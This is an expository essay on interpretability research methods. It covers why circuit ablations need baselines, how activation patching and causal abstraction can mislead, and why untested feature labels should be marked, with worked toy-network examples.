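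When Shi and colleagues replaced the missing outputs with ones from an altered prompt, removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits had a larger effect than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit, which is often cited as evidence for it, is not enough to judge it by.

Later work gives more reasons to compare circuits with a baseline and to test them on new prompts. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so a score of 0.2 there, though above zero, would be no evidence for a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 on variants of the prompts used to find them. One circuit's score fell from 0.33 on sentences with two people to −0.18 on sentences with three.

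### When interventions mislead

Models often have more than one way to produce an answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which ablating a component that seems important hardly changes the behaviour because other components compensate. An ablation with little effect is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part in the behaviour.

Patching can also produce the opposite error. Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component. The paper cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues showing that this can give a misleading result by activating a different pathway.

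For example, suppose an activation includes two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 on passages about bridges and 0 on other passages, but nothing later in the network uses it. The number b does affect the output, but it is 0 on all real text. A bridge passage therefore gives (1, 0), and any other passage gives (0, 0). A researcher takes the direction halfway between a and b and copies its value from a bridge passage into another passage, which changes the second passage's activation to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is no longer 0, and the researcher concludes that this direction carries information about bridges to later layers. In normal use, neither number carries that information to later layers.

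Patching a and b separately would reveal the problem. Patching a alone changes nothing because nothing downstream uses it, and patching b alone changes nothing because b is 0 in both passages. Checking the patched values against real text would also reveal the problem, because the combination (0.5, 0.5) never occurs there.

A more ambitious approach, causal abstraction, starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for parts of the network that correspond to its variables. The researcher swaps a variable's value in the algorithm, makes the matching swap in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. Even high agreement may be weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find explanations even for random networks. Part of the problem is that if the mapping between algorithm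 and network can be as complicated as the researcher likes, agreement may come from the mapping, much as a powerful probe can succeed by memorising words. Limiting the mapping's complexity helps, as does running the same search on networks with random weights.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes an intervention is sound but can't decide between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny network in which the input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is

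Y = A or B,

which is 1 if either component is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

A standard way to test a circuit is to keep its components and set the rest to zero. The output still equals X if we keep only A, only B, or both, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. A preference for small circuits rules out the one with both components but leaves "A does it" and "B does it", which contradict each other. Because A and B play identical roles, no general preference for simpler or neater explanations can choose between them. Switching off one component at a time doesn't help much either, because the output stays the same when only A or only B is off, so each looks unnecessary.

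We can set single components to chosen values and work out what each explanation predicts. The table shows the output when the input is 0.

| Intervention | Real network | "Only A" predicts | "Only B" predicts | "Both" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both components matches every row. More interventions can only help, because they can rule out explanations but never bring back one that has failed. It is hard, though, to know which interventions to try. Here we could see both pathways from the start, but in a large model a second pathway may be active only on certain inputs. The paper recommends that, until someone finds the right intervention, researchers report all the explanations that fit. For this network, they would report that either pathway is sufficient.

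The problem also arises outside examples built to show it. The same paper cites an exhaustive study of small networks by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found many incompatible circuits even after selecting for both faithfulness and small size.

### Should exploratory work go untested?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from testing, and there is a good case for doing so. Exploratory work produces hypotheses, and a strict test will discard some true ones. Greenberg's classification of African languages contained mistakes, but it replaced older groupings based partly on whether people raised cattle, and it gave specialists something better to test. Baxter and Manaster Ramer complain that their own field does too little exploratory work. They describe an aversion to forming hypotheses at all and a widespread belief that relationships beyond a certain age are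 not worth investigating.

Thomason replies that an untested grouping is fine as long as nobody calls it an established family. The same applies to labels. A list of 24,576 suggested labels for a dictionary of latents is a useful guide to what might be worth studying. But someone who later uses a latent labelled "deception" to monitor a model needs to know whether anyone tested that label, and they can't tell from the list unless the tested labels are marked.

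Thomason adds that some hypotheses about very distant relationships are empty because too little evidence survives to test them. Interpretability researchers seldom lack the evidence to test a label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of its recommended checks need at most one extra run of the model, and that others can reuse saved activations. Testing every label in a dictionary may still be too much work, but researchers can usually test the few that their paper's conclusions depend on.
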